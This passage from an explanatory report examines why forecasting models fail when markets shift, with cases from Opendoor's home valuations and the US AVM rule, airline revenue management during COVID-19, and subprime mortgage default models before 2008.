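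At first the results were good. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) reported a gross margin of 10.0%, up from 8.6% a year earlier, though the company still made a net loss of $173 million. The share of its listed homes on the market for more than 120 days fell from 51% in September 2025 to 9% in June 2026. In *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026), Opendoor claimed that it no longer needed a housing recovery to become profitable.

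By the end of September 2026 that share had doubled to 18%, still below the 30% for the overall market, according to Kollmann, in *Opendoor Just Posted Q3 Results*. Revenue was $1.02 billion, just short of what analysts expected, and the company's fourth-quarter forecast was also below theirs. Rapid buying probably helped keep the June figure low, because a newly bought home cannot have been listed for 120 days. September is a fairer test, since many of the homes bought in the spring could have reached 120 days on the market by then.

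Opendoor's new approach hasn't yet faced a reversal as sudden as the one in 2022. The market in 2026 has been weak for a while, and a company can price for a market that stays weak.

### List prices, pending sales and error bars

Owners publish asking prices months before a sale appears in public records. When a listing disappears, the owner has often accepted an offer, though the agreed price usually stays private until closing. Anenberg and Laufer therefore estimated the sale price of each delisted home from its final asking price and paired that estimate with the home's previous sale. Their 2008–2012 results are good evidence that this method shows a downturn earlier than recorded sales do, though three areas in one crisis are a small sample.

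Reusens and Vandenbergh (2025), in *A timely house price index for Belgium integrating listings and transactions*, used the first asking price instead. This gained about two more months but required more corrections, because they had to allow for the chance that a listing would sell, how long it would take and how far the sale price would differ from the asking price.

Those corrections depend on how sellers behave, which changes in a downturn. Trojanek, Hartigan and colleagues (2025) note that sellers tend to cut asking prices slowly in a falling market, because they dislike taking a loss and remain attached to earlier prices. If the gap between asking and sale prices widens from its usual 3% to 8%, an AVM that keeps subtracting 3% will overvalue houses by about 5%. Listings shorten the delay, but they are least reliable when prices are falling.

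A confidence interval can show how uncertain each valuation is. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (2023) uses conformal prediction, which bases the interval on the model's errors on past sales. In the simplest form of the method, if 90% of those errors were below 17%, the software reports a range of 17% either side of its estimate. The paper gives more weight to nearby sales, because automated valuations are more accurate in some areas than in others.

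These intervals work if future errors resemble past ones. With the 7% median error used earlier, a 90% interval would contain only about 84% of sale prices two months after the turn, and about 40% after six months. Each interval also describes only one house, so a lender can't use it to estimate the chance that all its valuations are wrong at the same time. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) develops intervals for changing conditions and applies them to Dubai apartment sales from 2008 to 2023. Such methods still need some sales from the new market before they can adjust.

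### What the American AVM rule requires

Since 1 October 2025, a federal rule has required American mortgage lenders and companies that securitize mortgages to have quality controls for the automated valuation models they use. According to the FDIC, a bank regulator and one of the six agencies behind the rule, these controls must aim to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test and review random samples, and comply with nondiscrimination law.

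These standards set no maximum error and no schedule for checking accuracy over time. National Mortgage News' *Automated appraisal valuation rules finalized* explains that each firm can design its own procedures to suit its size and risks. According to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), Congress also let the agencies add other factors they considered appropriate. The agencies added one for nondiscrimination but no separate standard for changing markets.

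Random testing could reveal a market turn, depending on how the firm measures error. If a lender pools a year of sales and reports the median absolute error, two bad months may barely change the result. Reporting the average signed error for each month would show the problem much sooner, and a lender could do this under the present rule. The rule covers valuations of a borrower's main home for certain lending and securitization decisions, so it doesn't apply to an iBuyer's offers to sellers.

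## What happened to airline pricing systems when COVID-19 hit?

Airlines faced a far larger shock in 2020 than Opendoor did in 2022. *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022), a summary of four industry conferences, reports that worldwide demand for air travel fell by 90 to 95% that spring. Airlines set most of their prices through revenue management, which uses a demand forecast to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. The forecasts relied on past bookings, which by April 2020 bore little resemblance to what customers were doing.

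### From booking records to seat limits

An airline sells the same economy seat at several fares, each with its own rules, and calls each combination a fare class. In an example from United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022), travellers can buy the two most expensive classes, at 600 and 500, up to the day of departure, while a cheaper class requires seven days' notice. The rules help to separate business travellers, who tend to book late and pay more, from holidaymakers. Customers who pay less usually book first, so if the airline sells them too many seats, it has none left for the people who would have paid 600.

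To set its limits, the airline starts with bookings on past flights and a record of which fare classes were open at the time, usually covering several years to capture seasonal patterns. It then estimates how many customers it turned away, because bookings understate demand when a fare class has closed. If a cheap class closed after 57 sales, the record shows 57 whether 60 or 90 people wanted that fare. Weatherford and Pölt studied this problem, and airlines call the correction "unconstraining".

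The software uses the corrected records to forecast demand for each fare class on each future flight. It also uses a booking curve, which gives the share of final bookings that normally arrive by each day before departure. An optimisation program then turns the forecast into seat limits. Eren, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting*, point out that these limits restrict the next bookings, which become the data for the next forecast. A forecast that starts too low can therefore make later forecasts even lower, a process airlines call spiral-down.

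### Littlewood's rule

The simplest version of the optimisation has two fares, a high one $f_1$ and a low one $f_2$. With $s$ seats left, Littlewood's rule is to sell at the low fare only if

$$f_2 \ge f_1 \, P(D_1 \ge s)$$

where $D_1$ is the number of high-fare customers still to come. The right-hand side is the expected revenue from holding the last of the $s$ seats for a high-fare customer. Airlines call this amount the bid price, since they should refuse any fare below it. For more than two fares, many use an extension called expected marginal seat revenue, which Peter Belobaba of MIT developed in the 1980s.

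Suppose a plane has 100 seats and fares of $400 and $150, and high-fare demand is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12. Then business travel collapses, and the mean falls to 8 and the standard deviation to 3.

| Seat held for high-fare customers | Expected revenue before | Expected revenue after |
|---|---|---|
| 8th | $398 | $200 |
| 9th | $398 | $148 |
| 30th | $319 | $0 |
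| 43rd | $161 | $0 |
| 44th | $148 | $0 |

Before the collapse, the airline should hold back 43 seats and sell up to 57 at the low fare. Afterwards, it should hold back only 8 and sell up to 92. If there are enough holidaymakers to buy every low-fare seat on offer, the airline fills about 65 seats and takes in $11,750 under the old limits, compared with about $16,500 under the new ones.

In 2020 there were rarely enough holidaymakers to reach the limit on cheap seats. If only 30 people want the low fare, the airline sells 30 cheap seats under either limit and loses no revenue on that flight from the outdated forecast. *COVID Task Force 7*, from PROS, which sells revenue management software, notes that a large excess of seats could push the bid price to zero. A bid price of zero doesn't help the airline choose a fare, so it needs to know how many more people would fly at $120 than at $150.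 Belobaba also said at a conference that year that estimating how customers respond to price becomes much more important when demand is low. So old seat limits probably did more damage when some travellers had returned than in the worst months, when planes were nearly empty.

### Which parts of the forecast broke

*Airline response to COVID-19* (2021), published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, collects accounts from airline staff. By early January 2021, American passenger numbers were 52% below their pre-pandemic level and departures were down 37%. Domestic flights were on average 61% full, compared with 85% a year earlier. An average of past years' bookings was therefore useless for forecasting total demand.

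The booking curve had changed along with the level of demand, so analysts couldn't simply scale the old forecast down. INFORMS put the typical booking horizon at around ten days. Suppose a route used to have 60% of its final bookings thirty days before departure, and now has only 20%. Ten bookings at that point would imply a final total of 17 on the old curve but 50 on the new one. The airline can't tell from the ten bookings alone whether demand has collapsed or customers are booking later, so even current sales were hard to interpret. Sander Stomph, a vice president at KLM, said the old booking curves were no longer relevant and the training data for machine-learning models were no longer valid.

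The fall in business travel affected the forecast for each fare class. It also weakened the link between late booking and willingness to pay more, because leisure travellers were now booking late as well. Some of them were less sensitive to price than before. Alex Matson of Alaska Airlines said at one of the conferences that leisure travellers had unused credits and a lot of saved-up holiday, and were travelling in ways they wouldn't have before the pandemic.

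Cancellations made bookings a poorer guide to how many people would fly. Nearly all tickets had become refundable, and Pegasus, a Turkish low-cost carrier, let passengers change theirs as often as they liked for free. Airlines normally forecast no-shows so that they can sell more tickets than seats, but unusually high no-show rates made this forecast unreliable too.

Airlines did not even know how many seats they would fly. Vinod's *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic* tracked how eight American airlines revised their December schedules. In 2019, their final December capacity was 98% of what they had published in September. In 2020, the schedules published in October still had 95% of September's figure, but this fell to 57% in November and ended at 56%. In October, the airlines were therefore setting booking limits for about 70% more December seats than they would fly. The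 cuts also distorted the records of demand. A cancelled flight has no passengers, however many people wanted to take it, and customers moved to another flight look like new demand there.

### A model that did no better than guessing

*Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (Garg, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) studied software that a major international airline used to price extras sold alongside the ticket. The software's model estimated how likely each customer was to buy. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen buyer a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer, was 75% in training, on data from March to December 2019. In later use the AUC fell to 50%, which is what random scores would achieve.

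The airline's team had tested the model thoroughly, but only on held-out data from 2019. By September 2020, customers were booking later, travelling alone more often and buying more one-way tickets. Garg and colleagues also list shorter stays as a change, but a one-way trip counts as a stay of zero days in their data, so this partly reflects the rise in one-way tickets. Their tests found shifts in who was booking and in how likely similar customers were to buy. The study doesn't report how much revenue the airline lost.

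### Manual forecasts and search data

Many airlines went back to forecasting by hand. Analysts had always adjusted the software's output, and Eren and colleagues describe close monitoring as common practice well before the pandemic, because the forecasts adapted slowly to sudden changes. In 2020 the analysts' adjustments became much larger. Forecasts also became coarser. Amadeus, another software supplier, told airlines that they would have too few passengers for detailed forecasts of individual city pairs.

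Air Canada needed a way to decide when to resume using historical data. According to Richard Cléaz-Savoyen, its director of revenue optimisation, it began with no-show forecasts and resumed once they gave consistent and stable results. It planned to do the same for demand, one market at a time. This is a sensible test, but a stable forecast can still be wrong, so the forecasts also need checking against actual bookings.

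Airlines also looked for data that would change before bookings did. Lufthansa added COVID-19 cases and vaccination rates to its forecasts, and Southwest used the number of people passing through airport security. Flight searches were the most common addition. Lucio Bustillo of Air Canada said that a jump in searches often came a week or two before a wave of bookings. Alaska Airlines found that Americans' searches for "vaccine appointment" were an early sign of recovery. That search term was useful because of the pandemic and would be of little use in a different crisis, so people still had to work out which data mattered.

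The new sources sometimes contradicted one another, and staff had to decide which to believe. Air Canada compared a machine-learning forecast with its existing one so that analysts could see where the two differed and decide whether to make a correction. During the pandemic, it also tested the machine-learning forecast on artificial data representing different rates of recovery. *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management* (Vinod, 2021) proposed relying less on forecasts and adjusting prices or capacity whenever key measures fell short of the plan.

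### How much the new methods helped

It is hard to say how much accuracy or revenue airlines recovered. *Assessing the Impact* (2021) describes a trial that Air Canada planned before the pandemic to test a new demand forecast on some routes over six months, with other routes as a comparison. COVID-19 arrived during the trial and changed revenues and flights so drastically that the researchers could not assess the forecast's effect. Such a trial depends on the two groups of routes keeping their earlier relationship, so the regime shift invalidated the test as well as the forecast.

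The available accuracy figures mostly come from suppliers or conference talks:

| Who reported it | Result | Why it is weak evidence about the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Sabre, a software supplier | Adding search data cut the average percentage error from 17.7% to 6.3% | The forecast was of total market size on 250 large North American markets, which is easier than forecasting each fare class on each flight |
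| Air Canada | Machine learning improved accuracy by more than 25% on 60 routes | The data came from before the pandemic |
| Amadeus and Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) | A new forecast improved accuracy by about 30% | The comparison was with forecasts made during the pandemic, when a poor forecast was easy to beat |

Amadeus' *Innovative airline revenue management forecasting gives SAS 30% enhanced accuracy*, a case study from October 2021, covers 922 routes that carried 91% of the airline's demand, so SAS didn't select only a few favourable routes. But SAS expected the improvement to settle at 10 to 15% in the long run. The case study also estimates a 1% revenue gain, probably calculated from the accuracy figure, because Amadeus uses a rule of thumb that a 10% improvement in accuracy can raise revenue by 1%. The rule comes from *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* (2019)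 by Fiig, Weatherford and Wittman, who acknowledge that others have often questioned whether better forecasts raise revenue at all. In the example above, a better forecast is worth nearly $4,800 on a flight with plenty of holidaymakers and nothing on a flight with only 30 of them.

Travel Weekly's *Pandemic prompts airline revenue management shake-up* reports that start-ups were winning customers by promising systems that relied less on historical data. The contracts show that airlines were dissatisfied, but they don't show that the new forecasts were more accurate.

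### Whether to learn from 2020 and 2021

As travellers returned, airlines faced a second problem. Their most recent data came from the pandemic, and a system that updated in the usual way would treat the low demand of that period as normal. Airlines could delete those data, give them less weight, or keep them.

The right choice depends on how much of the old demand comes back. The next table uses the same plane and fares and assumes enough holidaymakers to buy every cheap seat. An airline that deletes the pandemic data holds 43 seats for high-fare customers, and one that forecasts only from the pandemic data holds 8. Revenues are rounded to the nearest $50, and I assume a standard deviation of 6 when half the demand returns.

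| Average high-fare demand | Pandemic data deleted | Pandemic data only | Best limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (full return) | $23,200 | $17,000 | $23,200 |
| 20 (half returns) | $16,550 | $17,000 | $19,100 |
| 8 (none returns) | $11,750 | $16,500 | $16,500 |

If business travel recovers fully, keeping only the pandemic data costs an airline about $6,200 a flight. If half of it returns, both approaches do badly, and an estimate between the two would do better.

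Alaska Airlines had to decide early which historical data to use, because it moved to a new Amadeus system in September 2020. Skift (2020) reported that Alaska loaded only limited history and left out the spring cancellations so that its forecasts would represent normal operations. The airline planned to add a model later that year that would give more weight to recent demand.

Amadeus normally kept a year of data on departed flights and a year of sales for flights still to come. During the pandemic it froze the data on departed flights in their pre-pandemic state and left analysts to correct the forecasts by hand. It then developed the method that SAS tried. This method still uses the frozen data for seasonal and day-of-week patterns, because estimating a seasonal pattern takes at least a full year, but it re-estimates total demand, booking curves and willingness to pay from current sales.

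This compromise is attractive, and Garrow and colleagues report evidence from the method's developers that monthly and weekday patterns did stay stable. The risk is that some patterns depend on the mix of customers. Business trips are concentrated on certain days of the week, so the weekday pattern may change if fewer business travellers return.

Giving old data less weight avoids an all-or-nothing choice about what to delete. PROS's *COVID Task Force 6* explains that the company's software discounts past data exponentially, using the rate that would have minimised recent forecast errors. If the weight on an observation halves every thirteen weeks, data more than a year old get only about 6% of the total weight, so the forecast reacts quickly but reflects little of last summer. If the weight halves once a year, data more than a year old get 50%, so half the weight in a March 2021 forecast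 would still have been on data from before the pandemic. An airline expecting a full recovery would also want to give 2019 more weight than 2020, which discounting by age can't do.

*On the selection of relevant historical demand data for revenue management* (Ahlberg, Mirkina and colleagues, 2022) matches each future ferry departure with past departures that resemble it. A forecast for a quiet crossing in 2022 could then use data from quiet crossings in any year. The method still needs past departures that are similar enough, and in spring 2020 there weren't any.

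By 2026, deleting data from disrupted periods had become standard advice, at least from PROS. Jander's *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* (March 2026) recommends treating the affected weeks as missing data and then adjusting the forecast by hand. If demand on a route collapses for ten weeks, for example, analysts would remove those weeks and raise the next quarter's forecast modestly to reflect the expected rebound. PROS's *Beyond the Shock* describes learning to isolate such periods as a key lesson of the pandemic.

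Jander advises deleting data that don't reflect the demand an airline expects to return. But the forecast is supposed to estimate whether that demand will return. It is safe to assume it will after an ash cloud or a storm. If business travel falls and stays low for two years, deleting the data may remove the evidence that the market has changed. Jander suggests reassessing as conditions develop, but gives no figures comparing forecasts with and without the deleted data.

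Some airlines never got their old market back. For *Airline Revenue Management*, Himanka (2024) interviewed seven staff at an airline that was hit by the closure of Russian airspace in February 2022, straight after the pandemic. The closure changed the airline's routes as well as its customers, so neither 2019 nor 2021 was a good guide to the new network. The staff coped by using extra reports, working more closely together and finding ways around the limits of their software.

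Booking patterns still caused problems for Southwest Airlines in 2024, even without a crisis. In June, its *Form 8-K* (2024) forecast that second-quarter revenue per available seat mile (one seat flown one mile) would fall 4.0 to 4.5% from a year earlier, instead of the 1.5 to 3.5% previously forecast, mainly because of "complexities in adapting its revenue management to current booking patterns". The filing doesn't link the problem to the pandemic or describe how the patterns had changed. Southwest still expected record quarterly revenue because it was flying 8 to 9% more capacity than the year before.

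## Why did pre-2008 credit models underpredict mortgage losses?

In 2005 and 2006, American lenders made a very large number of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. The models that lenders, rating agencies and investors used to price these loans forecast far fewer defaults than occurred. Researchers have offered three main explanations: lenders were checking borrowers less carefully than before, house prices fell when most of the industry expected them to rise, and more borrowers defaulted at the same time than the models allowed for.

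### From a mortgage to a rated security

Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006, according to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009). Investors in a securitized pool of loans buy ranked claims on the borrowers' payments, known as tranches. The most junior tranche takes the first losses, and the most senior loses money only after every tranche below it has lost everything.

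Analysts worked up from the individual loan to the price of a tranche:

1. A default model estimated each borrower's chance of default from data such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's value).
2. A second estimate gave the loss on each default, after the sale of the house.
3. Analysts combined the two into a forecast of the pool's losses, including how high they might go in a bad case.
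4. A rating agency compared the bad case with the size of the junior tranches, and gave its top rating, AAA, to tranches with a large enough cushion below them.
5. Investors used the rating to decide what yield to accept.

Suppose a $1 billion mortgage pool has a junior tranche that absorbs the first 5% of losses, a middle tranche that absorbs the next 5%, and a senior tranche that absorbs the rest. If 10% of borrowers default and investors lose 40% of each failed loan, the pool loses 4%, and the junior tranche absorbs all of it. If 25% default and investors lose half of each failed loan, the pool loses 12.5%, so the junior and middle tranches become worthless and the senior tranche loses $25 million.

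When house prices fall, more borrowers default and each house sells for less, so estimates of the default rate and the loss per default are both too low. Subprime loans were especially exposed. In *The Panic of 2007*, Gorton (2008) explains that lenders managed the risk of these borrowers with a loan design that depended on rising house prices, and that the securities backed by these loans reflected the same design.

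### Lenders had less reason to check borrowers

Rajan and colleagues distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, which an outside investor can't verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant's job is insecure, or notice that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Collecting soft information costs money. It helps a lender that keeps its loans avoid losses from bad borrowers, but it doesn't raise the price of loans the lender sells, because that price is based only on hard information. In their theoretical model, lenders stop collecting soft information once they sell a large enough share of their loans.

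Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Ninety of them have a 5% chance of default and the other ten, whom an interview would identify, have a 60% chance. If the lender interviews applicants, it rejects the ten and 5% of its borrowers default. If it stops interviewing, it lends to all 100 and 10.5% default. In an example of the Lucas critique, a model fitted to the loans made with interviews would still predict 5%, because its inputs haven't changed.

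Interest rates support this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only 3% of the variation in rates on new subprime loans, but by 2006 they explained 50%. Rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, particularly at low scores. This counts against the rival explanation that cheaper funding simply led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. In that case, rates at a given score should have spread out, because lenders who knew which borrowers were riskier would have charged them more.

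To test the effect on forecasts, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitized roughly 35% of them. They then used the model to predict defaults within two years on loans made from 2001 to 2006, when the securitized share averaged about 70%.

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Share of defaults missed |
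|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. They were also larger for low-documentation borrowers, who gave the lender little or no proof of income. Even when the researchers refitted the model each year, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20 percentage points for these borrowers, compared with 10 points for those with full documentation. For low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization had spread so far, the errors were below one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

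The evidence is weaker for loans from the first two years, 2001 and 2002. The errors on these loans were about the same with and without full documentation, which isn't what a loss of soft information would produce. Mortgage rates fell sharply in the two years after the 2001 recession, and the model treated a high interest rate as a sign of a risky borrower. With its fitted coefficient of 0.231, a rate two percentage points lower multiplies the predicted odds of default by about 0.63, even if rates have fallen for everyone and the borrower is no safer. The fall in rates may explain some of the early underprediction.

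An, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, fitted models to subprime loans from 2003 and applied them to loans from 2006. The models could underpredict defaults by over 40%, even when given the actual change in house prices. The researchers attribute this error to changes in the model's parameters, meaning that the same borrower characteristics no longer implied the same risk. The results support this explanation but don't establish that weaker screening caused the change.

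### Analysts expected a price fall to be disastrous and unlikely

House prices are the main culprit for Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*. They write the growth in foreclosures as

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}$$

where $f$ is foreclosures, $p$ is house prices and $t$ is time. Investors could have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, $df/dp$, or where prices were heading, $dp/dt$. To find out which, the researchers read what five large banks and the rating agencies had written between 2004 and 2006.

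One bank published five scenarios in August 2005. A later paper quoted by Econlib (2013) identifies it as Lehman Brothers.

| House prices | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up 11% a year | 15% |
| Up 8% a year | 15% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% |
| Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% |

The bank's analysts calculated that a typical mortgage pool would lose 11.1% if house prices stayed flat and 17.1% in a scenario they called a "meltdown". Prices then fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by late 2008, estimates of the eventual losses on such pools ranged from 17 to 22%. The analysts had judged the sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices ($df/dp$) well, but they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%, so it added just 0.9 percentage points to the pool's expected loss. At a probability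 of 50%, it would have added 8.6 points.

One crash can't prove that the 5% estimate was wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but the reasoning behind such estimates was thin. Analysts at another bank called the chance of a national fall in house prices remote because annual prices had not fallen since at least 1972 and few economists expected a recession. Analysts at a third bank objected that the claim about past prices was true only before adjusting for inflation. Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010) found in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* that academic economists did little to correct the optimism during the boom.

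Standard & Poor's, one of the main rating agencies, made the opposite mistake. It considered a large enough fall in house prices but badly underestimated the effect, and this was the error that mattered for ratings. In September 2005 it tested a severe scenario in which prices fell by 30% over two years for half of the pool and by 10% for the rest. It forecast a loss of only 5.8% and no downgrades of investment-grade tranches. A bank that ran the same scenario got more than twice that loss. Rajan and colleagues also found that in 2005 and 2006 the cushion below AAA tranches was almost unrelated to how much the researchers' own model underpredicted defaults in the same pools. The agencies apparently did not demand more protection where the loans were worse than they looked.

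### Could the old data have shown the danger?

The industry's loan records covered hardly any periods of falling house prices. In June 2005, analysts at one bank refused to project losses for house prices falling by more than 2.5% a year, because the data behind their model included no meaningful decline. By December they were making such projections despite that gap.

Gerardi and colleagues tried to do better with property records from Massachusetts, where prices had fallen by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. They fitted models only to data available by the end of 2004, then supplied the actual prices after that date. They tested the models on people who had bought homes with subprime loans.

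| Data used to fit the model | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004, including a price fall | Just over half | One-third |
| 2000–2004, rising prices only | About 85% | 63% |

The longer history produced worse forecasts, even though it included a crash. Few people in the early 1990s had bought homes with subprime loans, so the older data held little evidence of how such buyers would behave. The shorter history worked fairly well because the model assumed a curved relation between foreclosures and the owner's equity. That curve happened to give sensible predictions for owners who owed more than their homes were worth, but a different curve might have failed. Rajan and colleagues also warn that a longer history can make forecasts worse by mixing data from different regimes.

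The loan records also counted a loan as a success when a borrower in trouble refinanced it. Someone who refinanced twice and then lost the house would appear as two repaid loans and one default, a failure rate of one in three. The Massachusetts records followed the owner instead of the loan, so they counted this as one purchase that ended in foreclosure. Refinancing was easy while prices rose, so the loan records made borrowers look safer than they were.

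Gerardi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the forecast of house prices, while An and colleagues find that unstable parameters did more damage. But even with the true path of prices, the better of Gerardi and colleagues' Massachusetts models missed 37% of foreclosures among 2005 buyers, and An and colleagues' model missed over 40% of defaults on 2006 loans. Rajan and colleagues added the true change in state house prices to a model that they refitted every year. This cut its average error on 2006 loans from 15.1 percentage points to 6.1, which is just under a fifth of actual defaults. The samples and definitions differ, but all three studies find substantial errors that a perfect house-price forecast would not have prevented.

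Weak screening may not account for all of this remainder. Gerardi and colleagues say that their model might have the wrong curve for the effect of falling house prices. Prices and lending standards also affected each other. Brueckner, Calem and Nakamura (2011) argue that lenders who expected prices to rise worried less about default and lent more readily to risky borrowers, whose demand for houses then pushed prices up further. Assigning a fixed percentage of the losses to each cause therefore makes little sense.

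### The same failure after private securitization collapsed

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), an FDIC working paper, found that default models kept failing after private securitization collapsed around 2008. In private securitization, banks package loans without a government-backed guarantee. This practice had not returned to any significant level by 2020, so if it explained why the models failed, they should have worked better after the collapse.

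Kiefer and Mayock studied loans made between 2004 and 2016 to borrowers of all kinds, including subprime. They fitted models to loans from some periods and used them to predict which loans from other periods would become seriously delinquent within two years. Both logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method, quickly became less accurate outside the period they were fitted to.

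One explanation is that a credit score or a loan-to-value ratio describes the borrower on the day of the loan, but later events cause default. Suppose two borrowers have the same score and each puts down 10%. After the first buys, prices rise by 15%, so he has plenty of equity and can sell the house if he loses his job. After the second buys, prices fall by 15%, so he owes more than the house is worth. A model fitted to borrowers like the first will underpredict defaults among borrowers like the second, even if the lender screened both with equal care. Kiefer and Mayock found evidence of this kind of instability in a long-running survey of household finances.

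This is a good reason to reject weaker screening as a general explanation for why default models fail. Screening may still have mattered before 2007, because different causes can produce the same sort of failure. Lenders also kept selling many mortgages to the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the end of private securitization did not return all the risk to the original lenders.

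Fitting to a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. A firm can't assume that a more flexible method will benefit more from a longer history.

### Why safe tranches failed together

The first two explanations concern how many borrowers would default on average. The safety of a senior tranche also depends on whether borrowers default at the same time. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a bank creates two claims on them. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do.

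| | Independent bonds | Perfectly correlated bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Junior claim fails | 19% | 10% |
| Senior claim fails | 1% | 10% |

The expected number of defaults is 0.2 in both columns, so an analyst who checked only the average default rate would see no difference. Correlation moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one. The senior claim is also sensitive to errors in the default rate. If each bond's true chance of default is 20% instead of 10%, the senior claim's chance of failure under independence rises from 1% to 4%.

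Many banks and investors modelled correlation with a Gaussian copula, a formula that combines separate default probabilities into a joint one. In its simplest form, each borrower $i$ has a score

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

where $M$ is the state of the economy, shared by everyone, and $Z_i$ is the borrower's own luck. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A borrower with default probability $p$ defaults if $X_i$ falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point with a share $p$ of that distribution beneath it. If $\rho$ is 0, the economy has no effect and defaults are independent. If $\rho$ is 1, only the economy matters, and identical borrowers all default or all repay. In a very large pool, the share that defaults in a given state of the economy is

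$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Consider a senior tranche that loses money if more than 25% of the borrowers default. The formula gives these chances of a loss:

| Default probability of each borrower | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 21% | 30% |

An analyst who assumes a default rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.05 would consider this tranche very safe. If either number is too low, the tranche is risky, and in this example the default rate matters more. Mistakes about screening and house prices would therefore have made senior tranches riskier than they looked even if the correlation had been right.

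Coval, Jurek and Stafford find that most of the real securities they examined could have earned their high ratings only if the agencies had been extraordinarily confident about both default risk and correlation. Their main example is the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which banks often built by pooling tranches from many earlier deals. Pooling thousands of mortgages mostly removes the risk from one borrower's illness or divorce, but not the risk from a national fall in house prices. If a CDO is made of middle tranches from a hundred such pools, those tranches are therefore all exposed to much the same risk.

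Correlation between defaults looked low during the boom because borrowers who lost their jobs could sell or refinance while house prices were rising. Defaults therefore depended mostly on personal bad luck. When prices fell, many borrowers lost this option at once. A copula with one fixed $\rho$ can't represent borrowers who are nearly independent in a boom and closely linked in a slump, so the correlation error was partly another result of failing to allow for a fall in prices.

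Even an accurate rating could have led investors to pay too much. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) describe many of these securities as "economic catastrophe bonds", because they default only in severe economic conditions. Losses at such times hurt investors more, since their other assets are falling too. Investors should therefore demand a higher yield than on an ordinary bond with the same chance of default. Coval and colleagues found that these securities paid far less than comparable alternatives.

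### What a shift detector could have caught

A shift detector compares a model's forecasts with outcomes and raises an alarm when the errors are too large to be chance. It could have caught the change in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and defaults by the end of 2003, when the two-year record of loans made in 2001 was complete. The late-1990s model's predicted default rate was off by four percentage points on about 129,000 loans. If defaults were independent, chance would typically produce an error of about 0.1 points. The actual error was a clear signal even allowing for a good deal of correlation between defaults. An alarm then would still have been useful, because about two-thirds of the loans that Rajan and colleagues studied were made from 2004 onwards.

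The alarm would have been easy to dismiss. Default rates were falling, from 16.0% on 2001 loans to 11.9% on 2003 loans, and only a comparison with the forecasts would have shown a problem. By the end of 2004, Standard & Poor's had also upgraded 11.1% of the mortgage securities it had rated BBB and downgraded only 2.0%. An analyst could have blamed the recession for the forecast errors, because a detector can show that errors have grown but not why.

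Interest rates on new loans offered an earlier clue than defaults did. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 14% of the variation in those rates in 2000 and 32% in 2003. But someone would have had to think of tracking this, and it's much easier to choose the right warning sign after the crisis.

Refitting the model in response to the alarm would have removed only part of the error. Yearly refitting cut the average error on 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points. That reduction overstates the benefit, because the refitted model used two-year outcomes for 2005 loans, which no lender could have known in 2006.

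A detector could not have caught the fall in house prices before it began. The S&P/Case-Shiller index of 20 cities turned negative by the end of the third quarter of 2006, but publication delays meant investors saw this only around the end of the year. By then lenders had made nearly all of that year's loans. An alarm at that point could still have stopped some lending and buying in 2007. The cost of insuring BBB-rated subprime securities from 2005 began to rise only in the first quarter of 2007, and the AAA-rated ones showed no trouble until August. In its monthly reports on house prices, one bank noted signs of stabilization from December 2006 to March 2007 and announced in September that prices were "near the bottom", then began its next report, in November, with the word "UGLY!"

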